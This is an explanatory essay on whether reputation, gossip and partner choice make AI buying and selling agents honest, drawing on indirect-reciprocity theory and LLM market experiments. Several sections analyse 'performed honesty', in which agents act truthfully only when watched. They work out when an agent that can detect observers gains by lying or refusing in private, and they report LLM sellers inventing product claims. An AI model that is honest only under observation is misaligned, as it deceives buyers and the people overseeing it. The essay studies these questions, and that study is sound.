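# Reputation, gossip and the judging of motives: do they make populations of AI agents honest?

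## What are reputation, gossip and partner choice, and what would count as real honesty?

Reputation, gossip and partner choice let a group reward good conduct without a court. Members remember what others did, tell each other about it, and choose other partners when they dislike what they hear. Biologists and economists developed the theory of these pressures to explain help and trade among animals, people and firms. The same pressures now apply to AI agents, programs that buy, sell and negotiate for their owners, often with other such programs. It is an open question whether the pressures make these agents honest or only better at appearing honest.

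Suppose an AI agent is buying a used laptop, and two selling agents offer the same model at the same price. Each has made about 400 sales with almost no complaints, and other buyers' agents speak well of both. The buying agent asks each seller why, in an earlier sale, it mentioned a worn battery that the customer had not asked about. One answers that refunds cost more than a small discount. The other answers that the customer had a right to know. The second answer sounds better, so a seller without scruples might give it too. The buying agent has only the records, the gossip and the explanations, and it can't check either seller's actual motives.

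Buying agents are already in everyday use. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reports that by October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, Meta's personal agent, and that shopping is its most common use. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees for a week, and no human stepped in once trading began. In the run that counted, where every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

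Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built a laboratory version of the laptop case, with GPT-4o playing both buyers and sellers. Each seller privately sets a true quality and an advertised quality. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's tally of good and bad ratings, and they learn the true quality only after paying. The price depends on the advertised quality, while the production cost depends on the true quality. A seller who faces no penalty therefore earns P(advertised) − C(true) on each unit, and can get the high price at the low cost by making poor goods and advertising them as good.

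### Basic terms

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, to choose what it says and does over many steps. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), for example, agents running on DeepSeek-V3 receive a description of a simulated marketplace, write out their reasoning about strategy, and then choose an action such as accepting a trade or cheating on it.

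Much of the theory uses the donation game, which is far simpler than a market. A donor can choose to give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b. If c is 1 and b is 3, a donation leaves the donor at −1 and the recipient at +3, and a refusal leaves both at 0. When everyone gives once and receives once, each player ends 2 ahead, but a player who received and never gave would end 3 ahead. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play a version in which no pair meets twice, so a recipient can never help the donor in return. Giving can then benefit the donor only if third parties help those who have helped others, which is called indirect reciprocity.

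An agent's reputation is what others believe about it based on its past conduct or reports of that conduct. Observers use an assessment rule to decide whether an act earns a good or bad reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest such rule, image scoring, under which a donor's standing rises with every donation and falls with every refusal. More complex rules also depend on whether the recipient deserved help. In a market, a good reputation attracts customers, and a rating counts for more when it is based on more transactions, so five stars from three thousand buyers attract more business than five stars from three.

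Gossip is a message from one agent to another about a third who is absent. In the version Zhu and colleagues study, the recipient broadcasts a comment on the donor to the whole group. Partner choice is the freedom to pick, refuse or leave a partner. The buying agent uses it when it buys from one laptop seller instead of the other. *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness* (Rossetti, Hilbe and Hauser, 2022) reviews experiments in which people strongly preferred partners who had cooperated before.

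The buyer would like to know each seller's type, which in game theory means a player's hidden disposition or preferences. One type of seller would never misdescribe a laptop, while another would do so whenever that was profitable. A mimic is an agent of an untrustworthy type that copies the visible behaviour of a trustworthy one.

An agent's discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. At 0.9, a profit of 100 in the next round is worth 90 today, and the same profit a round after that is worth 81. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player gains by changing strategy alone. Universal refusal is an equilibrium of the donation game because, where nobody else ever helps, a lone donor only loses c. Zhu and colleagues prove that universal helping can also be an equilibrium if players value the future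 enough and withhold help from known refusers.

Selection is any process in which more successful agents, prompts or models are copied or kept more often. A company that tries ten prompts for its sales agent and keeps the one with the highest sales is selecting, even if nobody there reads what the agent told customers.

### Cooperation and truthfulness

Studies of these pressures often fail to distinguish between cooperating, telling the truth about the world and telling the truth about oneself. An agent cooperates when it gives something up for someone else's benefit, as a donor does. A seller tells the truth about the world when it says what it believes about the condition of a laptop's battery. It tells the truth about itself when it correctly reports what it wants, what its owner has instructed it to do, or why it recommended one laptop over another. An agent can do one of these without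 doing the others. A generous donor may lie about its reasons for giving, an agent that bluntly refuses to help is truthful but uncooperative, and a seller may describe every laptop accurately while hiding an instruction to steer buyers towards old stock.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes a similar distinction between the two sorts of truth. It says people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world", and it lists sincere assertion separately from not lying about oneself or one's reasoning. Both kinds of honesty are different from being correct. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, counts a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false and intends the listener to accept it. By that definition, a selling agent that misreads a specification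 sheet and repeats the error to a buyer has not lied.

Most of the theory measures cooperation. In the basic donation game, a donor gives or refuses and observers judge the donor for it, but nobody makes a statement. The main results that Zhu and colleagues report for this game are rates of cooperation, image scores, payoffs and a measure of inequality. A proof that reputation sustains helping therefore doesn't by itself show anything about lying. To apply it to honesty, one has to treat telling a truth that leaves the speaker worse off as a kind of donation. A seller who admits that a battery is worn gives up part of the price (c) and spares the buyer a larger loss (b). This works fairly well for facts that third parties can check later. It works badly for truths about oneself, since outsiders seldom learn why a seller spoke up.

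Some philosophers would tie honesty more closely to cooperation. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) define an honest act as one that gives another party objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. Under this definition, cheating at a game is dishonest even if the cheat never speaks. Misleading truths are dishonest too. In an example they borrow from Coleman and Kay, a man asks his new girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She truthfully answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. A count of false statements would miss her answer. Even under this broader definition, donating and answering truthfully are different acts, so experimenters have to measure them separately.

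### A test for real honesty

Real honesty is a disposition to tell the truth even when a lie would benefit the agent and nobody would find out. Performed honesty is truthful or truthful-looking conduct that lasts only while it earns a good reputation. They differ in what the agent would do if circumstances changed, which suggests testing for real honesty by removing the audience, the prospect of future interactions or the chance of detection, and checking whether the agent still tells the truth.

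A little algebra shows why removing any one of them is enough. Let g be the immediate gain from a lie, p the chance that the lie comes out, L the business the liar would then lose in the next round, and δ the discount factor. An agent that cares only about its payoff lies when

g > δpL.

With no audience, nobody stops doing business with the liar, so L is zero. With no future, δ is zero. If nobody can check the claim, p is zero. In each case the right-hand side is zero, so a performer will lie for any gain, while a really honest agent still tells the truth. For the laptop seller, the test might be a private sale that nobody rates, the last sale before the seller closes down, or a question about how carefully the previous owner treated the machine.

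People do not always behave as well when their reputation is not at stake. Cabral and Hortaçsu, cited by Lei and colleagues, found that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before the sellers left the site, although some may have left because their business was already failing. Rossetti and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which participants won trust by agreeing to help without checking what it would cost them, but were more likely to check when they could do so in secret.

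In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in a simulated market, where language-model sellers lose reputation for invented product claims in one condition but not in another. Yang, Wang and colleagues want sellers to avoid lying because it would lose them sales. They call this self-interested honesty, which is performed honesty by the definitions above.

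Failing this test is stronger evidence than passing it. If a seller starts lying when the ratings stop, the ratings were at least part of what kept it truthful. If it stays truthful, it may be honest, or it may suspect that someone is still watching. The size of the temptation also matters, since an agent that won't lie for $5 may lie for $5,000.

A record made under observation can't distinguish the honest seller from the performer as long as δpL exceeds g, because both always tell the truth. If the buyer starts out thinking the seller is equally likely to be either, then by Bayes' rule the odds are still even after 400 truthful sales, or 4,000. The record does rule out clumsier liars. A seller that misdescribed one laptop in ten, and whose buyers always noticed, would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of completing 50 sales without a complaint.

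An agent can act honestly for a time in order to gain more from a later betrayal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as capital that an agent can preserve by honest dealing or cash in with a single deviation, after which it starts again from a worse position. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also brings in larger sums to steal. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe a character called Malevolent Melanie, who helps her victim and speaks cooperatively to win his trust so that she can later take all his money. Each of these helpful acts looks honest on its own but is dishonest as a step in her plan, which does not appear in any record of what she did. Gossip only adds witnesses to the same acts, and an explanation, like the one about the customer's right to know, is another act that a mimic can copy.

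### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that faking honesty is so hard or so likely to fail that the easiest way to look honest is to be honest. An agent that fakes it has to work out before each lie whether anyone could check it, keep track of what it has told to whom, and absorb the losses when it misjudges. Suppose that one dealing in ten offers a safe lie worth 5, so that taking every such chance gains the agent an average of 0.5 per dealing. If it also misjudges one dealing in 200, and loses 150 in business each time it is exposed, its mistakes lose it an average of 0.75 per dealing. An agent that never considers lying would do better. Exposure may be especially damaging for widely used models. Anthropic observes that Claude, because it talks with so many people, is in "an unusually repeated game" in which a single incident of dishonesty can damage later trust.

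There is some evidence that calculated lying is hard. Yang and colleagues told selling agents to invent only as much as they could without triggering a penalty based on complaints. The models (Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash) invented far more than that. Between 47% and 77% of the claims they added were false, and their reputations fell sharply. However, all four are well behind the models now in use, and a perfectly rational liar in the same market would have stayed just below the threshold and avoided the penalty.

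The rival hypothesis is that selection acts only on appearances. Buyers choose agents based on records, gossip and explanations, and companies keep the agents that sell. Nobody rewards honesty itself, so an agent that looks just as honest but lies when it is safe to will earn more and spread. Yang and colleagues' work supports this hypothesis too. They showed the same four models, now acting as buyers, an honest listing and a copy with invented features added. Gemma-3-27B, the least credulous, chose the copy 80% of the time when it contained one false feature, and Llama-3.3-70B chose it almost every time. The experiment compared only listings, so it measures how much a false claim attracts buyers but not how far a bad reputation would have offset that.

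Owners may be no better judges than buyers. In two of the parallel runs of Anthropic's office market, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 bargained for some participants, who got measurably worse prices. Yet participants rated the fairness of deals by the weaker and stronger models almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Those ratings concern bargaining skill, which is easier to observe than honesty.

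Whether a performer does better than an honest agent therefore depends heavily on how well it can tell a safe lie from a dangerous one. In the arithmetic above, a performer that misjudged one dealing in 1,000 instead of one in 200 would still gain 0.5 per dealing from its lies but lose only 0.15 to its mistakes, so it would do better than the honest agent.

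## When does a good reputation make good conduct pay?

An agent deciding whether a lie is safe has to estimate how often its conduct will come to light. The theory of indirect reciprocity gives the minimum frequency at which good conduct benefits the agent. Nowak and Sigmund derived this threshold for donations in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (1998), so it applies to honesty only as far as an admission that harms the speaker resembles a donation.

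In the image-scoring model, every player's score starts at zero, rises by one point when the player helps someone and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player has a strategy, a number k, and helps anyone whose score is at least k. In one simulation, 100 players with random strategies had about 2.5 encounters each per generation, then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, all the players had k = 0, so they helped anyone whose score was not negative.

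To find the conditions for this result, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the model to two strategies. Defectors never help. Discriminators help a partner unless they know that it refused to help the last time it was a donor. A discriminator knows a given partner's record with probability q.

Let c be 1 and b be 5, and put a single defector among discriminators. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a discriminator pays 1 and receives 5, for a net gain of 4. The defector pays nothing, but it gets help only from partners who don't know its record, so it averages 5(1 − q). Discriminators do better when

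b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b.

Here c/b is 0.2. The defector averages 2.5 and dies out if partners know its record half the time, but averages 4.5 and spreads if they know it only one time in ten.

Cooperation requires long enough lives as well as known records, because a newcomer starts with a good name and can benefit from it until its first refusal. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With the same payoffs, the threshold is 1.5 rounds if everyone knows every record, 2.3 rounds if q is 0.5, and 9 rounds if q is 0.25. The expected number of rounds plays the same role here as the discount factor in Zhu and colleagues' proof for gossiping agents.

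Large groups make the condition harder to meet. When about ten bystanders saw each donation, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and only 18% in groups of 100. A market with millions of agents therefore can't rely on eyewitnesses.

### Why image scoring fails

Image scoring penalises the players who enforce it. A discriminator that refuses to help a known cheat loses a point, just as the cheat did. With c at 1 and b at 5, refusing saves the discriminator 1 but puts at risk help worth 5 on its next turn as recipient. A player who cares only about payoffs should therefore help everyone, including cheats, and once most players do so, cheating becomes advantageous again. Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations cycled endlessly in this way. Discriminators displaced defectors, unconditional helpers slowly replaced discriminators by chance, and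 then defectors returned.

Mistakes make the problem worse. In *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) describe a bad image under this rule as contagious. Suppose a player means to help but fails. The next donor refuses to help that player and gets a bad image for it, another donor then refuses to help that donor, and eventually nobody helps anyone. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* credits this objection to Leimar and Hammerstein and to Panchanathan and Boyd, who raised it in the early 2000s.

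### Judging the recipient as well as the act

The remedy is to let a donor in good standing refuse a bad recipient without losing its good name. The economist Robert Sugden proposed such a rule, called standing, in 1986. A stricter rule, stern judging, also gives a bad name to anyone who helps a bad recipient. Ohtsuki and Iwasa later searched all 4,096 combinations of an assessment rule and an action rule in which observers may consider the act and both parties' previous reputations. They found eight, now known as the "leading eight", that keep cooperation close to complete and resist any rare mutant.

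The table shows the reputation a donor receives in each case. It draws on the full list of eight rules in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025). The eight do not include image scoring or shunning. Shunning gives a donor a bad reputation for any dealing with a bad recipient.

| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
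|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good if the donor was good before, otherwise bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| All of the leading eight | Good | Bad | Varies | Good if the donor was good before, otherwise varies |

*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) reports simulations of 64 tribes, each with 64 players and its own rule for judging conduct. Tribes that lost a conflict shifted towards the winner's rule. Stern judging was the most successful rule under every kind of conflict simulated. Pacheco and colleagues attribute its success to its clarity. In every encounter, one choice earns a good reputation and the other a bad one, and a single good act restores a lost reputation.

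Glynatsi and colleagues calculated what a good name is worth. Under simple standing and stern judging it is worth exactly b, one extra donation received, because a reputation lasts only until the player's next turn as donor. They also worked out how much error these two rules can bear. Let μ be the chance that observers assign the wrong reputation, e the chance that an intended donation fails, and ε the chance that a refusal passes for a donation. Cooperation is stable if

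b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − ε)].

When all three are 10%, b needs to be only about 1.54 times c. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that ε may reflect deceit, since defectors have a reason to misrepresent what they did. If there are no other errors, the condition becomes 1 − ε > c/b. With c at 1 and b at 5, an agent that can fake donations without effort gains by doing so only if it fools the public more than 80% of the time. This matches Nowak and Sigmund's threshold, because 1 − ε is the chance that the public finds out about a refusal.

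### When observers disagree

These favourable results assume that all observers agree about each person's reputation. If observers judge privately, one mistake can spread. Suppose Ann helps Ben, and Carl misreads this as a refusal. Dora then helps Ann. Under stern judging, everyone else thinks well of Dora, but Carl, applying the same rule, thinks badly of her for helping someone he considers bad. When Carl later refuses to help Dora, the others think badly of him. Ann, Dora and Carl have now each lost reputation with part of the group, though none of them did anything wrong in their own view.

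*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) found that most of the leading eight are no longer stable when observers judge privately and sometimes misread what they see. Even when one of the eight evolves, frequent errors may reduce cooperation considerably. Schmid and colleagues measured the spread of disagreement in a population split equally among followers of standing, unconditional helpers and defectors. Observers misread 5% of acts, but followers of standing considered one another bad 11.6% of the time.

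Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, tested 258 strategies against each other under private assessment. Without errors, 15 cooperative strategies resisted every possible mutant across the starting conditions tested. With errors, only the strategy of refusing to help anyone did. The test is demanding, since a strategy fails if even one mutant can invade, but the results show that the stability of the leading eight depends heavily on agreement between observers.

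Researchers have modelled several ways to restore that agreement. The simplest is to replace the labels "good" and "bad" with a graded score. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) let observers add or subtract a point after each act and treat anyone at zero or above as good. If an observer mistakes a good act for a bad one, a donor with a score of 3 drops to 2 for that observer and still counts as good. With these scores, four of the leading eight kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of acts. This conflicts less with Perret and colleagues' result than it seems to, because the graded rules competed only with strategies of always helping or always refusing. They also relied on everyone using the same scale and threshold.

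In their work on generosity, Schmid and colleagues found that forgiveness made reputations less accurate when errors were present. When observers occasionally gave a good reputation where the rule called for a bad one, followers of standing considered each other bad 12.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. They also considered 13.9% of defectors good, up from 7.5%. Forgiveness added disagreement because some observers forgave when others didn't. Occasionally helping a recipient with a bad reputation worked slightly better, reducing the rate at which followers considered each other bad to 10.9%, but it never led to full cooperation.

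Generosity does stabilise image scoring, but it gives helpers no advantage over defectors. In the generous version that Glynatsi and colleagues analyse, with c = 1, b = 5 and no errors, observers overlook a refusal 80% of the time. A refusal then saves 1 and carries a 20% chance of losing 5, so refusing and helping yield the same on average, and selection favours neither.

Disagreement also shrinks if observers take the donor's perspective. In the example, Carl would approve of Dora's help because she believed Ann was good. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, varied the chance that observers did this, from never to always. Average cooperation ranged from near zero to near one. Stern judging produced the most cooperation when observers always took the donor's view, but it did poorly when they never did. Image scoring did best in that case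 because it ignores the recipient's reputation, which leaves observers less to disagree about.

This remedy requires observers to know what the donor thought, and a donor can lie about that. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, give the example of a donor who avoids helping by pretending to have a low opinion of every partner. Observers would excuse each refusal if they believed the donor. A selling agent could likewise claim that it withheld information only because it thought the buyer was a fraudster.

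Radzvilavicius and colleagues therefore studied public institutions, in which a few appointed observers pool their judgements and broadcast a single reputation for each player. With b at 5, c at 1 and error rates of 2%, an institution of suitable size and strictness produced high cooperation under all four rules they tried (image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning). Two members were usually enough. Earlier work with a single public observer had found that image scoring and shunning generally couldn't raise cooperation above 50%. Image scoring and shunning need a lenient institution that calls a player good if either member does, since otherwise one encounter with a bad player can set off a chain of refusals to cooperate. Stern judging and simple standing work best if both members have to agree. Players could also ignore the institution, but following it spread by imitation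 because players who followed it did better.

An online marketplace that shows every buyer the same seller rating removes disagreement in much the same way. The rating may still be wrong, and all these models allow for observers who make mistakes but not for observers who lie.

### What selection rewards in these models

Graded scores and public institutions make reputations more accurate records of what players did, but add no information about why they did it. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* lists the four action rules in the standard models where reputations are either good or bad: help everyone, help nobody, help only the good or help only the bad. These rules either respond to the partner's reputation or ignore it, and none includes a motive.

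Among these rules, selection favours discriminators, which consider the recipient's score when deciding whether to help. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated players that considered their own score but ignored the recipient's, fewer than 0.1% of encounters were cooperative. Unconditional helpers are perhaps the nearest thing in the model to agents that are good regardless of reward. They do no better than discriminators when defectors are absent, and they do harm in the long run because defectors can exploit them.

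Two agents that always act alike receive the same payoff, whatever their reasons. In the replicator equation, the usual description of selection in this field, a strategy's share x of the population changes at the rate x(P − A), where P is its payoff and A is the population's average payoff. If honest agents and performers have the same P, only chance can change the ratio between them. A population could therefore drift from mostly honest agents to mostly performers, and its conduct would differ only when no one was watching.

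Selection can favor players that help others only until their own reputation is good enough. Nowak and Sigmund also simulated players that considered both their own score and the recipient's. When everyone could see every score, players using the most common strategy helped recipients in good standing only while their own score was below 1, because a higher score would have brought no further benefit. When only some players saw each donation, those using the most common strategy kept helping until their score reached 4, because some of their good deeds would go unnoticed. Cooperation settled at 55% of encounters in the first case and 57% in the second.

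### An agent that knows when it is being watched

When an agent can act differently in private, its good conduct in public may be only a performance. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) models this case. Everyone sees what happens in a public encounter, but news of a private one gets out only some of the time. The "honest" strategy helps good recipients in both settings, while the "hypocritical" one helps them in public and helps nobody in private.

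Let s be the share of encounters that are public and r the chance that a private one becomes known. The overall chance that others learn what a donor did is then m = s + (1 − s)r. A donor who refuses a good recipient in private saves c. With probability r the news gets out, and the donor loses b on each turn as recipient until others next see it helping, which takes 1/m turns on average. Helping in private therefore pays if

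c < rb/m.

Suppose that half of all encounters are public, c is 1 and b is 5. If one private encounter in five becomes known, m is 0.6, and refusing in private saves an agent 1 but loses it 1.67 on average. If only one in twenty becomes known, the average loss is 0.48, so the hypocrite gains by refusing. The loss equals the saving when about one private encounter in nine becomes known.

If public encounters make up 90% of the total, the break-even point rises to nearly one in five. Frequent public encounters give a donor more chances to repair a bad name, so refusing in private does the donor less harm.

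Passing the break-even point doesn't guarantee honest conduct. When one private encounter in five becomes known, hypocrisy is also stable under some assessment rules, and whichever strategy is already common tends to persist. Of the 256 rules that Ohtsuki and colleagues examined, 48 can make hypocrisy stable, compared with 9 for the honest strategy.

A player who follows the strategy that Ohtsuki and colleagues call honest may help in private only because the risk of exposure makes helping in the player's interest. They acknowledge this cynical reading, and in their model the strategy is stable only when that risk is high enough.

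The hypocrite knows only whether an encounter is public. An agent that could also tell which private encounters would become known would do even better. If half the encounters are still public and one private encounter in five becomes known, others learn what the donor did in six encounters out of ten. Over ten turns as donor and ten as recipient among honest players, an honest agent gives up 10 and receives 50, ending 40 ahead. The agent that can tell which encounters will become known donates only in those six. Its reputation is just as good, so it also receives 50 and ends 44 ahead. It saves c each time it doesn't donate and loses no help from others, so its advantage over the honest agent doesn't depend on b. If every agent adopts this strategy, however, each receives help only six times in ten and ends just 24 ahead.

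Few agents could predict exposure perfectly. An agent that can only estimate its chance of being seen should refuse to help when that estimate is below cm/b, which is 12% in this example. This is the earlier condition for lying, g > δpL, with the saving c as the immediate gain and b/m as the future loss. An agent that can never be more than 88% sure it is unobserved would help every good recipient, in public and in private, for purely selfish reasons. If it became better at detecting observers, it would start refusing in private, while an honest agent would keep helping and earn less.

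## What keeps gossip truthful?

Few agents see what a stranger has done, and in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations a few eyewitnesses could not sustain much cooperation in a large group. An agent could learn about strangers by dealing with them, but *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* notes that this takes time and risks exploitation. Gossip takes less time and carries less risk, since one witness can inform any number of others.

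Gossip also helps observers agree, which most assessment rules require. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) describes a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which observers judge donors privately, then gossip before the next round of donations. Without gossip, opinions stay private and disagreement spreads, as it did in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, while unlimited gossip gives everyone the same opinion, as if a public institution had announced it. Kawakatsu and colleagues derived a critical duration, the amount of gossip that cooperation needs. In *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, Giardini and Vilone (2016) also found that cooperation needs a great deal of gossip, although group structure limited the damage from garbled messages.

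Agents can all agree on a false report, because the conversations that produce agreement can spread false reports too. Lying also takes little effort. A selling agent can send a thousand buyers a message falsely claiming that its rival hides worn batteries, and it may win some of the rival's customers.

### When gossipers can lie

*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) added lying to an earlier model by Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak. In that model, each agent keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad. Between donations, randomly chosen agents ask each other about a third agent and adopt the answer they get. The earlier work showed that enough gossip keeps the lists in agreement even if speakers sometimes make mistakes.

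Számadó and colleagues gave each agent one of four ways to answer. Honest agents reported what they believed, flatterers called everyone good, slanderers called everyone bad, and inverters said the opposite of what they believed. At the start, 80% of agents were honest and 80% followed a cooperative strategy, while the rest had random strategies. Both the answering and the cooperation strategies could then evolve.

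Cooperation nearly always collapsed in simulations by Számadó and colleagues. They ran 1,700 simulations for each of four assessment rules, with c at 1 and b between 1 and 5, and counted cooperation as surviving if it was still above 5% after 10,000 generations. It survived in 96 runs under simple standing, 89 under shunning, 2 under image scoring and none under stern judging. Starting with 90% honest agents and 90% cooperators raised the count only to 107 under simple standing and 105 under shunning.

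Stern judging, which won Pacheco and colleagues' contest between tribes, did worst when gossipers could lie. Számadó and colleagues think simple standing and shunning are less sensitive to false information because, under both rules, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets the same reputation whether or not it helps.

Lies erode agreement with each round of gossip. Suppose 90 of 100 agents correctly believe that Ann is good, and one agent in five is an inverter. If inverters are as likely as anyone else to be right about Ann, a listener hears the truth with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Once every agent has replaced its opinion with what it heard, about 74 are right. After a second round about 64 are right, and after a third about 59. Much of this decline comes from honest agents sincerely repeating lies they have heard.

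Cooperation fails once enough opinions are wrong. Számadó and colleagues express observers' ability to tell good from bad as q = 1 − 2μ, where μ is the chance that a reputation is wrong, so q is zero when reputations are no better than chance. Cooperation again requires q > c/b. With c at 1 and b at 5, it can survive only while fewer than 40% of opinions are wrong, and in the example 41% are wrong after three rounds. More gossip would speed up this decline, though fresh observations would slow it.

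The model gives honest gossipers no advantage. A speaker loses nothing by answering, gains nothing from the listener's later choices and suffers no penalty for lying. The share of honest agents therefore drifts at random until there are enough liars to make reputations unreliable, and then agents that never help take over. When the runs ended, the mix of honest and dishonest gossipers looked random. The simulation therefore shows that truthful gossip can disappear by chance if it brings no benefit, and that cooperation then collapses, but not that liars do better than honest agents.

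### The gossiper's stake

Real gossipers often care what happens to the people they talk to and about. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, model this through fitness interdependence, the extent to which one individual's success affects another's. Let V<sub>r</sub> be the gossiper's stake in the receiver and V<sub>t</sub> its stake in the target. A stake of 0.2 means that the gossiper gains 0.2 whenever the other party gains 1, and a negative stake means that it gains when the other party loses. If D<sub>r</sub> and D<sub>t</sub> are what the receiver and the target gain when the gossiper tells the truth instead of lying, the truth pays when

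V<sub>r</sub>D<sub>r</sub> + V<sub>t</sub>D<sub>t</sub> > 0.

Suppose a buyer asks a gossiper about a seller who cheats. If the gossiper tells the truth, the buyer saves 100 and the seller loses 60 in profit. The table shows the gossiper's gain from telling the truth for each combination of stakes.

| Stake in the buyer | Stake in the seller | Gain from telling the truth | More profitable report |
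|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | −0.1 | 20 + 6 = 26 | Truth |
| −0.2 | +0.1 | −20 − 6 = −26 | Lie |
| +0.2 | +0.1 | 20 − 6 = 14 | Truth |
| −0.2 | −0.1 | −20 + 6 = −14 | Lie |

In the top two rows, the gossiper's best choice depends only on which party is its friend and which is its rival. A friend of the buyer and rival of the seller should always expose the cheat, and a rival of the buyer and friend of the seller should always cover for it. In the other rows, the choice also depends on the amounts. For example, a gossiper with a stake of 0.2 in the buyer and 0.5 in the seller, perhaps because it earns a commission, would lose 10 by telling the truth.

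The truth can also affect the receiver and the target in other ways. If the seller is honest, the truth benefits both parties, so a gossiper with a positive stake in each should tell it. When the receiver is deciding whether to help a deserving target, the truth lowers the receiver's payoff by c and raises the target's by b, so the gossiper gains from telling it if V<sub>t</sub>b > V<sub>r</sub>c. When the truth would lead the receiver to punish a cheat at a loss to itself, it harms both, and a gossiper with a positive stake in each does better to lie.

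A rival seller with no stake in the buyer gains by accusing a competitor of cheating, whether or not the accusation is true. It will therefore make it either way, so a buyer who knows the rival's motive can learn nothing from the accusation. A gossiper with no stake in either party gains nothing from telling the truth or lying. Every gossiper in Számadó and colleagues' simulation is in this position.

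Some evidence suggests that people gossip this way. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Peters and Fonseca in which people lied more to members of another group when the truth would have benefited them. But Wu and colleagues knew of no study that had tested their model directly. The model assumes that receivers believe whatever they hear and that lying carries no risk for the gossiper.

### Penalties for lying

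A gossiper that cares about its own reputation lies under the same condition as any other agent, when g > δpL. In the second row of the table, g is 26. If one false report in ten is exposed and the gossiper values the future as much as the present, it must stand to lose more than 260 from exposure to stay truthful.

Penalties also require someone to expose the liar, and the accuser may be lying too. Számadó and colleagues call this the problem of second-order honesty. If agents check each other's gossip and report what they find, somebody has to check those reports as well.

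"People are adept at detecting gossipers' lies but may not reward honesty", according to the subtitle of Fonseca and Peters's 2021 paper on gossip. If listeners merely ignore a lie, the liar doesn't benefit, but it also loses nothing and can try again with the next listener.

### Checking several sources

A listener can also ask more than one gossiper. If each source tells the truth 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. If all three repeat the same rumour, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the listener will be more confident than it should be.

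In *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, Samu and Takács (2021) tested this safeguard on 234 students in Budapest. In each round, students played two prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate but both do better if both cooperate. After five rounds, they could send each other happy, neutral or sad faces about other players and privately score how much they trusted everyone. Their pay then depended partly on how their average score compared with those of five assigned rivals, which gave them a reason to disparage those rivals.

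After hearing gossip about someone, some students could ask for a second opinion. Others could reply to the gossiper, which was meant to imitate a social bond. A control group could do neither. Neither safeguard raised cooperation, which averaged 41.8% in the control group, 40.3% with replies and 30.9% with second opinions.

Students did send more negative messages about their rivals. Second opinions removed this bias when little money depended on reputation, but not when the stakes were ten times higher. Second opinions also often conflicted with the first. Students who could ask for them trusted one another less, with an average trust score of 37.5 out of 100, compared with 47.9 in the control group. The test of social bonds was weak because exchanging faces with an anonymous stranger is very different from friendship.

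Students also rewarded gossiping, whatever the gossip said. Those who sent gossip gained about half a point of trust, while those who could have sent it but didn't lost almost 4 points. The closest thing to a penalty for unreliability was that negative messages from people with bad reputations had little effect.

Reputations were still informative despite the slander. Messages generally matched what the sender had seen, and students who had cooperated more in the past received more cooperation from others. This was true in every condition. But cooperation fell from 52.1% when gossip began to 29.6% in the last round, so accurate reputations weren't enough to sustain it.

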